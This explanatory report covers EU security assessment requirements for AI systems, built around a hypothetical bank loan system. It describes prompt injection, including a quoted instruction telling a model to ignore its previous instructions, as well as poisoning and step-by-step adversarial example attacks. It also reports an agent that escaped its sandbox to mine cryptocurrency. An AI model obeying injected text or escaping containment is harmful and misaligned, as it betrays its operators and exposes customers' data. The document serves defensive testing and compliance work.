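# Security assessment requirements for AI systems: testing against attacks, responding to incidents and setting the rules

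## What a security assessment of an AI system is

A security assessment of an AI system is a structured examination of how well the system withstands deliberate abuse. Assessors check whether an attacker could corrupt what the system learns, manipulate what it does or steal what it holds, and whether the people who run it would notice and could recover. The system includes the model and the data, software, instructions, tools and interfaces around it, and an attacker may get in through any of them.

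ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, requires developers to test every model, application and system they release "as part of a security assessment process". The organisation that runs the system must test it again before deployment, and both should use independent testers with skills relevant to the system. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the assessment.

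### The loan system

Suppose a bank takes applications for personal loans online, about 300 a day. (All figures for the bank are illustrative.) Applicants fill in a form and upload scans of payslips, bank statements and identity papers. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, labels each scan genuine, altered or unreadable. The bank's engineers made it by downloading a pre-trained image model from a public repository and training it further on the bank's own scans. A scoring model, trained on the bank's past loans and their repayment, then rates the applicant from 0 to 100. The engineers retrain it every three months. Finally, an assistant built on a large language model rented from an outside company reads the uploaded files, queries the customer records and drafts a decision. A loan officer approves or changes the draft.

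Under EU law, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of this loan system. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. The loan system is also a high-risk AI system, which means that its use is one of those for which the EU AI Act sets its main requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the evaluation of people's creditworthiness as an example of such a use.

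### What there is to protect

An assessment needs a list of the things an attacker might want or use. ETSI requires developers and operators to keep a full inventory of their assets, including the connections between them. The bank's inventory would start with its training data, which consists of the loan histories and the labelled scans. It would then list the model weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The inventory would also include the standing instructions the bank has written for the assistant, which practitioners call a system prompt, and the tool it has given the assistant for querying customer records. The interfaces are also assets, including the upload page, the loan officer's screen and the link to the outside company's language model, as is the underlying infrastructure of servers, networks and staff accounts.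 The connections matter because the assistant reads whatever an applicant uploads and has access to customer records that the applicant does not.

Most machine-learning research concerns models, while the AI Act regulates whole systems. Nolte and colleagues therefore read the Act as requiring an assessment of each component, then an overall judgement that combines the results. Combining them is difficult because the components depend on one another. A classifier may do well in its own test and still leave the bank exposed if the assistant accepts a forged payslip as genuine.

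Security specialists sort the damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, takes its definitions of these properties from an older information security standard. Confidentiality means that information stays out of reach of unauthorised people, organisations and processes. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". Availability means that those with authorisation can reach and use something when they need it. The bank loses confidentiality if a stranger obtains an applicant's salary from the assistant, integrity if someone rewrites repayment records, and availability if a flood of junk files makes the upload page fail.

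The definition of integrity suits a database better than a model, because an attacker can get a forged payslip past the classifier without changing any record or weight. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead defines an integrity violation by its outcome, in which the attacker forces the system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. For generative systems, it adds a fourth kind of violation, misuse, in which a user gets round the developer's restrictions on a model's output.

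### Security, robustness and safety

Security concerns deliberate attacks. If an applicant changes a few pixels of a forged payslip so that the classifier labels it genuine, that is a security problem. Robustness concerns unintended errors and noise. If the bank's new scanners produce slightly darker images and the classifier begins to reject genuine payslips, that is a robustness problem. Nolte and colleagues give the similar example of a hospital's new X-ray machine, which can change how the images look. Safety concerns harm from any cause. A borrower who falls into debt because the system recommended a loan she could not afford has suffered the same harm whether a forger, a bad scan or poorly chosen training data caused it.

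The AI Act separates security from robustness. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies", and paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Machine-learning researchers, however, use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberate attack, which the Act treats as cybersecurity. EU law is also inconsistent. Nolte and colleagues point out that the older Cybersecurity Act counts unintentional causes among cyber threats. They also note that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They attribute this difference to a provider having more control over its own system's faults than over attacks by third parties.

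The distinction changes how one tests. Noise causes errors more or less at random, so an average error rate describes its effect fairly well, but an attacker searches for the errors. Suppose the classifier passes one forged payslip in 1,000 (again an illustrative figure). That rate may be good enough against careless forgers, but the bank can learn little from it about the risk from someone who can keep adjusting the same forgery until it passes.

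### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

The loan system is software, so the usual checks for weak passwords, unpatched servers and carelessly granted access rights still apply. Recital 76 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers attacks through the underlying infrastructure as well as attacks on training data and trained models. CEN and CENELEC leave conventional security out of their draft only because other standards cover it. But a bank that ran only the conventional checks would miss many attacks on the training data and the model.

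One reason is that a model learns its behaviour. When a programmer writes a rule to reject applicants below a certain income, a colleague can read the rule and try values on either side of the limit. But a training algorithm derived the scoring model's rule from past loans, and that rule is spread across the weights, where no reviewer can simply read it. Testers can try the model on chosen inputs, but good results on those do not guarantee a good result on the next. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms currently lack information-theoretic security proofs, which some cryptographic methods have under certain conditions. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

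Weaknesses in AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary bugs. A developer can usually trace an ordinary bug to faulty code, correct it and confirm that the fault is gone. A classifier that can be fooled by altered pixels often has no faulty line of code and may be working as designed. Its developers can retrain it, filter its inputs or have a person check its decisions, but a retrained model needs testing again because its behaviour may have changed in other ways. Nolte and colleagues suggest recognising such weaknesses through a thought experiment, which asks whether the vulnerability would disappear if hand-written rules replaced the model. The weakness to altered pixels would disappear, but a stolen database password would be just as useful to a thief, so the password is a conventional weakness.

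Data can also act as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. The loan system has the same weakness, since an applicant could hide instructions in white text on a white payslip.

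In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a model's input to divert it from its intended use. The injection is direct if the user types the instructions and indirect if they are in a document or web page that the model reads. SQL injection is a similar, older problem in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent it because the database engine never treats the typed text as a command. A language model doesn't separate commands from other text in this way. It receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and that they should limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

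### Five attack classes and five tasks

Article 15(5) lists what the technical measures for a high-risk system must address "where appropriate". In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from; CEN and CENELEC extend the term to data that a model retrieves while in use. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component, such as the downloaded image model in the bank's classifier, before a developer builds it into a system. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The Act also calls this class of attack "model evasion". A confidentiality attack extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions that their owner meant to keep private. Model flaws are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit.

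That last definition is partly a guess at what the legislators meant. Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart to "model flaws" in machine learning, and the term is an odd last entry in a list of attacks because it describes a kind of weakness. They propose reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a vulnerability specific to AI, which is broad but usable. The list does not name prompt injection, but the phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" seems broad enough to cover it, and CEN and CENELEC have given threats to generative models their own heading.

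For each class, the Act sets five tasks: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Preventing an attack means keeping it from succeeding. CEN and CENELEC define detection as identifying an attack or an attempted one, during training or in operation. Responding means acting on the alarm, and resolving means removing the cause and returning the system to a sound state. CEN and CENELEC define control as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

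A dishonest broker could send a bank several hundred small loan applications from invented florists and repay every loan on time. When the bank next retrains its scoring model, the model would learn to rate florists as safe borrowers, and the broker's real florist clients would then apply for large loans.

- Prevent: the bank caps the share of training records that can come through any one broker.
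- Detect: an analyst compares the scores for each trade before and after every retraining.
- Respond: the engineers bring back the previous scoring model and send florists' applications to a person. (ETSI recommends that operators always be able to restore a "known good state".)
- Resolve: they delete the broker's records and train the model again.
- Control: any loan above a set amount needs a second officer's signature, which limits the loss even from poisoning that nobody has found.

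Of the tasks in Article 15(5), only prevention keeps attackers from succeeding. The others are needed because, as CEN and CENELEC concede in their draft, nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. An assessor who measures only how often attacks succeed therefore leaves most of the article's tasks unexamined.

### EN 304 223 and prEN 18282

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The standard covers AI systems intended for deployment, including generative ones, but not those that academics build purely for research. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life, with four for secure design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions, most of them addressed to developers, system operators or "data custodians", who control data permissions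 and data integrity. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For example, the bank would have to log what its users and the system do, but ETSI only recommends analysing those logs for signs of attack.

CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, issued the draft prEN 18282 in May 2026 to support Article 15(5) in particular. A provider following it would describe the system's circumstances, identify vulnerabilities and threats, determine the risks, choose measures, test them and document all of this. The part on measures divides each of the Act's five attack classes into the five tasks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation, so an assessor has to judge the provider's reasons as well as check off measures.

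DIN, the German standards body, gave 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on the draft (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards, under which a draft can be published without a formal vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The draft would carry legal weight under the AI Act only once the Commission had accepted it as a harmonised standard. Article 15 of the Act applies to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

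## Deciding what to protect and from whom

The bank cannot test its loan system against every conceivable attack, so it has to choose which ones to test. Security specialists record this choice in a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. Two teams testing the same classifier can report very different results because they assumed different attackers.

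The draft from CEN and CENELEC puts this work before any measure or test. Clause 5 gives a general framework, and clauses 6 to 9 go from circumstances and assets to vulnerabilities, threats and risks. The results feed into the risk management for the whole AI system, so the bank does not need a separate process for security.

### Circumstances and assets

In the draft, a system's environment consists of the long-term factors that influence its security, while its circumstances are short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. The bank's environment includes its servers, its staff and its contract with the language-model company. Its circumstances might include a holiday week with only one loan officer on duty. If she has to check all 300 of a day's applications in an eight-hour shift, she has 96 seconds for each. An assessor who looked only at the environment would note that a person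 checks every decision, but would miss how weak that check is during such a week.

ETSI requires an asset inventory. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in non-binding guidance that providers also list the people who work with those assets and record who has access to each one. In its worked example, a small company that supplies a system for granting public aid lists its data scientists, developers, project managers, systems team and some sales staff. The company keeps the resulting matrix in ordinary office software and shares it on an internal wiki. This is inexpensive and sensible, but the matrix would also help an intruder, so it belongs in the inventory too.

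The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre for public bodies, adds assets that engineers may overlook, such as access rights, suppliers, working procedures and AI agents (systems that take actions through tools with limited supervision). In the centre's survey, Irish public bodies named ungoverned use of AI tools as a current concern. For example, a loan officer who pastes a payslip into a public chatbot puts customer data on a system missing from the bank's inventory.

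The inventory also shows where access is too broad. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The bank's assistant needs only one applicant's records at a time. If the engineers gave it a login for the whole customer database because that was quicker to set up, the inventory should reveal this.

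### Vulnerabilities and threats

A vulnerability is a weakness, and a threat is something that could exploit it. For example, the assistant is vulnerable because it can't separate commands from other text, and an applicant who hides commands in a payslip is a threat. CEN and CENELEC have the provider link vulnerabilities, threats and measures to one another. The links show which threats have no measure against them, and which measures address no threat and may be a waste of money.

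Some of the bank's vulnerabilities are in the language model, which the bank rents and cannot inspect. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, so that operators can include those threats in their own threat models. Operators must then pass the information on to end-users. The language-model company would therefore have to warn the bank about prompt injection, and the bank would have to warn its loan officers.

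Such warnings may contain little. The AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a provider might offer only high-level caveats, and that those companies have few procedural means of demanding more. The bank should treat the supplier's warning as a starting point for its own tests.

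A threat model also goes out of date. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat threat modelling whenever they introduce or update a setting or configuration option. Suppose the bank lets the assistant email applicants about missing documents, without changing the model itself. Previously, a hidden instruction could only distort a draft that a loan officer would read. Now it could also make the assistant email customer records outside the bank.

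### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

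The access an attacker is assumed to have can decide the result of a test. Suppose, for illustration, that testers try to get 100 forged payslips past a bank's classifier. If they may upload each forgery once and get no feedback, 2 of the 100 pass. If they may upload 1,000 versions of each and see the classifier's confidence every time, 60 pass. If they have the classifier's weights, 95 pass. A success rate reported without the assumed access would be close to useless.

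The rates differ because an attacker who knows more about the model can find a successful change with less searching. An attacker with the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and change the pixels accordingly. An attacker who sees only confidence scores has to estimate those effects by making changes and watching the scores. Some methods need only the labels, and move an image step by step along the boundary between two labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-only techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

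At the bank, 1,000 uploads would equal more than three days of applications, so the bank ought to notice them. But a forger may be able to develop most of the attack without using the bank's classifier. Attackers can train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it with full knowledge of how it works, and then use them on the real target, where they often work too. A forger can also download the public image model on which the bank's classifier is built. For this reason, AESIA advises providers to avoid widely known models as far as possible. If the bank decides that training its own model from scratch would cost too much, it should assume that an attacker has partial knowledge of its classifier. If an employee copies the weights, even that assumption understates what an attacker could know.

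Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. They note that published defences have repeatedly withstood the weak attackers they were designed against, then failed against stronger attacks. Real attackers, however, often use cruder methods. In one case they describe, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. This sample is biased because it excludes attacks good enough to make the detector confident. Still, the bank should test against blurred payslips as well as calculated pixel changes.

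### Two checklists

The index in NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, gives the assessor a ready-made list of attacks. It sorts them by what the attacker achieves and gives each an identifier. One part covers predictive AI, which includes the bank's classifier and scoring model, and another covers generative AI, which includes the assistant. The assessor can write beside each entry how it applies or why it does not. This turns up attacks that a bank might not think of. In an energy-latency attack, for example, the attacker chooses inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of computation. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which for a scoring model would reveal that the person had once borrowed from the bank.

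MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes case studies. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining access to a model, so an assessor can use it to trace an attack step by step. MITRE (2026) traced attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in this way and looked for the techniques attackers relied on, since blocking one of those could stop several attacks.

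The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for the September 2025 version, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide for security analysts, gives about 101 for the May 2026 release. Some of the growth reflects more thorough cataloguing as well as new attacks. MITRE (2026) credits one project, Secure AI, with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. An assessment should state which release it used, because even a complete check against the 2025 version would now miss many techniques.

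Both lists also leave things out by design. Vassilev and colleagues exclude conventional attacks on the platforms that run AI systems and do not aim to be exhaustive. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describe a separate catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework, which a bank would also need because the broker with the invented florists is partly a machine-learning attacker and partly a conventional fraudster. A checklist can prompt an assessor to ask about poisoned data, but an assessor needs to know the loan business to think of brokers.

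### Ranking the risks

CEN and CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the probability of an incident and the size of the resulting loss or disruption. A note to the definition associates this risk with harm to an organisation. The AI Act's general definition of risk is wider and combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, if a bank leaks an applicant's salary, the harm to her may cost the bank nothing unless she complains, so a bank that counted only its own losses would rank the leak too low. AESIA tells providers to start from the risks to people's rights and freedoms.

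The usual way to rate a risk is to score its likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This works tolerably well for accidents. If scanners have failed about twice a year for ten years, two failures next year is a reasonable forecast. But an attacker chooses when to strike and may wait for the holiday week. A broker poisoning the bank's training data leaves a clean record of repaid loans until engineers retrain the scoring model, so the bank would see no incidents while the attack was under way. Multiplying also gives a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5).

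It is often easier to estimate whether an attack would pay. Ignoring the risk of arrest, a forger profits on average if *p* × *G* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *G* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of an attempt. Suppose again, for illustration, that the classifier passes one forgery in 1,000, a loan brings in €20,000 and a convincing forgery costs €200 to make. The expected gain is €20 per attempt, so the forger loses money on average. If software cuts the cost of a forgery to €10, the attack pays, although the bank's system is no weaker than before. This estimate is also rough, and it does not apply to someone who attacks out of spite, but it shows the assessor which changes to watch for.

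MITRE also helps by grading techniques on the evidence for their use. The grade "feasible", for instance, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, which is little indication of whether anyone will try it on this bank.

The table gives high priority to serious harm that an ordinary applicant could cause, and medium priority to attacks that need a special position or long preparation. Low priority means the bank could recover quickly. All entries are illustrative.

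| Asset | Attacker | Route | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Applicant | Hidden instructions in a payslip, which the assistant follows | Other customers' data leaks | High |
| Classifier's labels | Forger with the same public image model | Forgery tuned offline, then uploaded | Loans on false incomes | High |
| Loan histories | Broker | Small repaid loans before retraining | Scoring model favours the broker's clients | Medium |
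| Downloaded image model | Whoever can alter it in the repository | Hidden trigger in the weights | Forgeries with the trigger pass | Medium |
| Scoring model's weights | Employee or contractor | Copied file | Outsiders can rehearse applications | Medium |
| Upload page | Anyone | Flood of junk files | Applications stop for some hours | Low |

The bank then links each row to a measure. For the customer records, it can restrict the assistant's query tool to the applicant whose file is open. The database would then refuse a request for anyone else's salary, even if a hidden instruction had taken over the assistant. Testers can check this by planting such an instruction. ETSI has operators choose controls based on cost and their own tolerance for risk, and warns that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with those controls in place. Before it sees any test results, the bank should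 separately decide how good they must be.

### When there is no third party

Every row in the table has a human attacker, in line with Article 15(5), which requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". Recital 76, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, refers to "malicious third parties". On a narrow reading, neither phrase covers the bank's own employee, and "unauthorised" fits poorly with an applicant who is entitled to upload a payslip. AESIA reads the article broadly, counting staff who act outside their proper functions as third parties and including legitimate users who use a system for illicit purposes, such as extracting earlier users' queries. That reading is sensible because the article would otherwise exclude some of the most likely attackers, but AESIA's guidance does not bind a court.

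However "third parties" is read, the term does not easily cover a system that starts an attack itself. NCSC-IE describes a 2025 case in which developers reported that an autonomous agent had begun mining cryptocurrency without authorisation. The agent had exploited insecure connections to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and unusual network traffic revealed the activity. No outsider had altered the agent's use. If someone had hijacked it with hidden instructions, Article 15(5) would have applied to the hijacker's interference, even if the victim was another company.

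The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC has the same problem. Its definition of an attack includes attempts to steal an asset or use it without authorisation, which could describe the agent's mining. But it takes its definition of cybersecurity from Recital 76, including the reference to malicious third parties. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the list of vulnerabilities in Article 15(5) suits agents badly, because it covers tampering at particular points and overlooks harmful plans that unfold over time. They also consider the Act's robustness rules too narrow, because those rules focus on technical faults and largely leave out agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways.

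Other rules cover part of the gap. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models deals with loss of control and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its provider's control. Those provisions apply to providers of models with systemic risk, so they might cover the bank's supplier but not the bank. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only those they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this covers behaviour nobody foresaw. It should cover such behaviour by the bank's assistant, because the bank chooses the assistant's tools and can limit the damage without predicting the cause.

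The bank should therefore add a row to its table with the assistant itself in the attacker column. The row is low priority while the assistant can only read one applicant's records and write a draft. The engineers should reconsider it before the bank lets the assistant send email or run code.

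## Testing a classifier against altered inputs

The bank's threat model gives high priority to a forger who keeps altering a false payslip until the classifier labels it genuine. To test for this, the bank's testers take forged payslips that the classifier catches and search for small changes that get them through. Each altered payslip that gets through is an adversarial example. The draft from CEN and CENELEC has a separate part on adversarial testing, with provisions on choosing the relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker knows.

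### The attacker's problem

A computer stores a greyscale scan as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Call this list *x* and the correct label *y*. For a forged payslip, *y* is "altered". The classifier *f* turns *x* into a score for each label. The loss *L* is a number that is small when the correct label scores high and grows as that score falls. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

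choose *d* to maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), subject to ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

Here *d* is the list of changes, one per pixel, ‖*d*‖ is their overall size, and *e* is the budget, the largest size the testers allow. Researchers measure size in two main ways, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One is the largest change to any pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker make every pixel up to 8 levels lighter or darker. The other is geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A length of 1.0 allows a change of all 255 levels to one pixel, or 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. Testers want to know whether a person would notice the changes, and both measures are only rough substitutes for that.

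The formula counts any wrong label as a success, but the forger needs "genuine" and gains little from "unreadable". The bank's testers should therefore lower the loss for "genuine" instead. This is called a targeted attack, and it is harder to achieve. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for one of the others. Four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the researchers had chosen in only 22% to 54%.

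Testers also need to start from forged payslips. Changing a few dozen pixels can turn a salary of 1,400 into 4,400, and the classifier should detect this. If a test started from genuine payslips and counted any change of label after a small edit as an error, a classifier would score higher by missing forgeries.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack the testers have tried, within a stated limit on how much each input may change. True robustness is the share it would label correctly under every change within that limit. Testers can't try every change, because there are too many. If each pixel's brightness can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, it can take up to 17 values, so a small scan of 224 by 224 pixels has up to 17 to the power of 50,176 versions. Robust accuracy is therefore an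 upper bound on true robustness. A better attack can lower it, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that other attacks would fail.

A classifier's measured robust accuracy depends on which attacks testers use. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for it. One model's robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when testers added altered images they had made using the older model it was built from.

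### A gradient-based test

The usual white-box test, in which the testers have the weights, is projected gradient descent.

1. The testers add a small random change to the forged scan, within the budget.
2. They calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether making it lighter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Developers use the same calculation in training, but apply it to weights.
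3. They move every pixel a small step, say 2 levels, in the direction that helps the attack.
4. They pull back any pixel that has gone over the budget, and round the values so that the result is a valid image file.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result stops improving, then start again from other random changes.

With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 200 might go to 202, 204, 206 and 208 in successive rounds, but no further. The number of rounds matters, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000, depending on the defence.

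The test should cover every step a scan goes through between the upload page and the model. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about scanned invoices. They had to reverse-engineer how each model resized and rescaled its input, and then altered the original image so that the result was a file someone could send. If the bank's testers altered only the shrunken image inside the system, they would not know whether any uploaded file could produce it.

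### A query-only test

Without the weights, testers can still estimate the gradient. They draw a random pattern of tiny changes, submit one scan with the pattern added and one with it subtracted, and compare the scores for "genuine". If the scores are 0.12 and 0.10, adding the pattern raises the score. Averaging over many patterns gives an approximate gradient, and testers can then follow the steps above.

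An attacker does not even need the model to return a score. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads the text in a scan, using only the text it returned. The attack's score was the similarity between that text and a reference text. The number of queries for each estimate does not depend on the number of pixels. The experiments are only a pilot, but the model repeated itself, stopped early and leaked parts of its prompt. The bank's assistant reads the same uploads as the classifier, so it needs this test too.

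A forger can also prepare the altered scan on a substitute model and upload it once. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) considered such transfer attacks weak and wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the best typically succeed less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues did better against commercial models current in spring 2026. They prepared their images on public models using a technique from 2016, without knowing the targets' weights. When they altered eight photographs of historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news", the six models they tested labelled the events fake in 37.5% to 100% of trials.

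Images with prominent text were harder to attack. For medicine boxes, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255, probably because the models could read the labels. This is somewhat reassuring for the bank's assistant, since a payslip is mostly text. It may be less relevant to the classifier, which looks for traces of editing and may not use the text at all.

### How weak tests mislead

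Many defences have looked strong only because the test was weak. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose developers had presented them as robust to white-box attacks. Seven of them hid the gradient, for instance by first cleaning the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Gradient-based tests then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

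Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. To get past a cleaning step, they ran the image through it as usual but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This was accurate enough because the step was meant to change the image very little. Against defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

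Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. Developers began to run them on their own defences, but often not well. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 newer defences, nearly all of which had been tested adaptively, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero, so the loss jumps when the image changes even slightly. Its developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, against attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. They had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each step, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%.

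Tools meant to recognise adversarial examples need the same scrutiny. Another of the 13 defences added noise to images and flagged those whose scores shifted unusually. Its developers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another category, and the detector caught none of them. If the bank buys such a tool, its testers should attack the tool and the classifier together.

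Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a hidden gradient:

- a single-step attack beats one with many steps;
- a query-only attack beats a gradient-based one;
- an unlimited budget does not bring the attacker's success to 100%;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

Checking for these signs takes little effort, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, includes a comparison of white-box and black-box results. However, finding none of the signs is weaker evidence than finding some. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases, especially among defences that add random noise.

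Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Language-model agents could not yet write and run code then. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether such agents can break published image defences by themselves. The bank should not count on forgers lacking the expertise to design an adaptive attack.

### Adversarial training

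Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. Developers alter the training images to fool the model as it trains, and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. They look for the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker could cause by altering each image within a set limit, averaged over the training images. They can't calculate that largest loss exactly, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent. This makes training slow, because with a ten-step attack each update of the weights needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The defence also depends on the attack used in training, since a model trained against a weak attack will not resist a strong one.

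Athalye and colleagues found no hidden gradients in the best-known version and measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47%. RobustBench now lists that version at 44.04% and the best model at 73.71%. The table shows the best results on four standard tests. The first row comes from RobustBench, and the others are AutoAttack results that Bunzel (2026) collected in *VanillaBench*. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and ImageNet has 1,000.

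| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The scores in the last three rows may be too high. All three models use a method called MeanSparse, and one MeanSparse model's score on the first test fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when testers adapted their attack to it. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard from after 2024, which suggests that progress has slowed or that researchers have stopped submitting.

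Making a classifier more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 budget, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best robust CIFAR-10 model is only about one point less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's undefended reference model, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. But its developers used a larger network and 300 million synthetic images, which is more than most banks could manage.

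Suppose the bank receives 900 scans a day and adversarial training lowers the classifier's ordinary accuracy by 5 percentage points. That is 45 more wrong labels a day. If most of them are genuine payslips labelled "altered", the applicants will face delays and suspicion. According to Athalye and colleagues, training against small changes to every pixel also gives only limited robustness to other kinds of change.

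### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no later attack can overturn, though only for small changes. The method is simple. Testers make many copies of a scan, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, classify all the copies and take the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label cannot change if the attacker's change is shorter than

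*R* = *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

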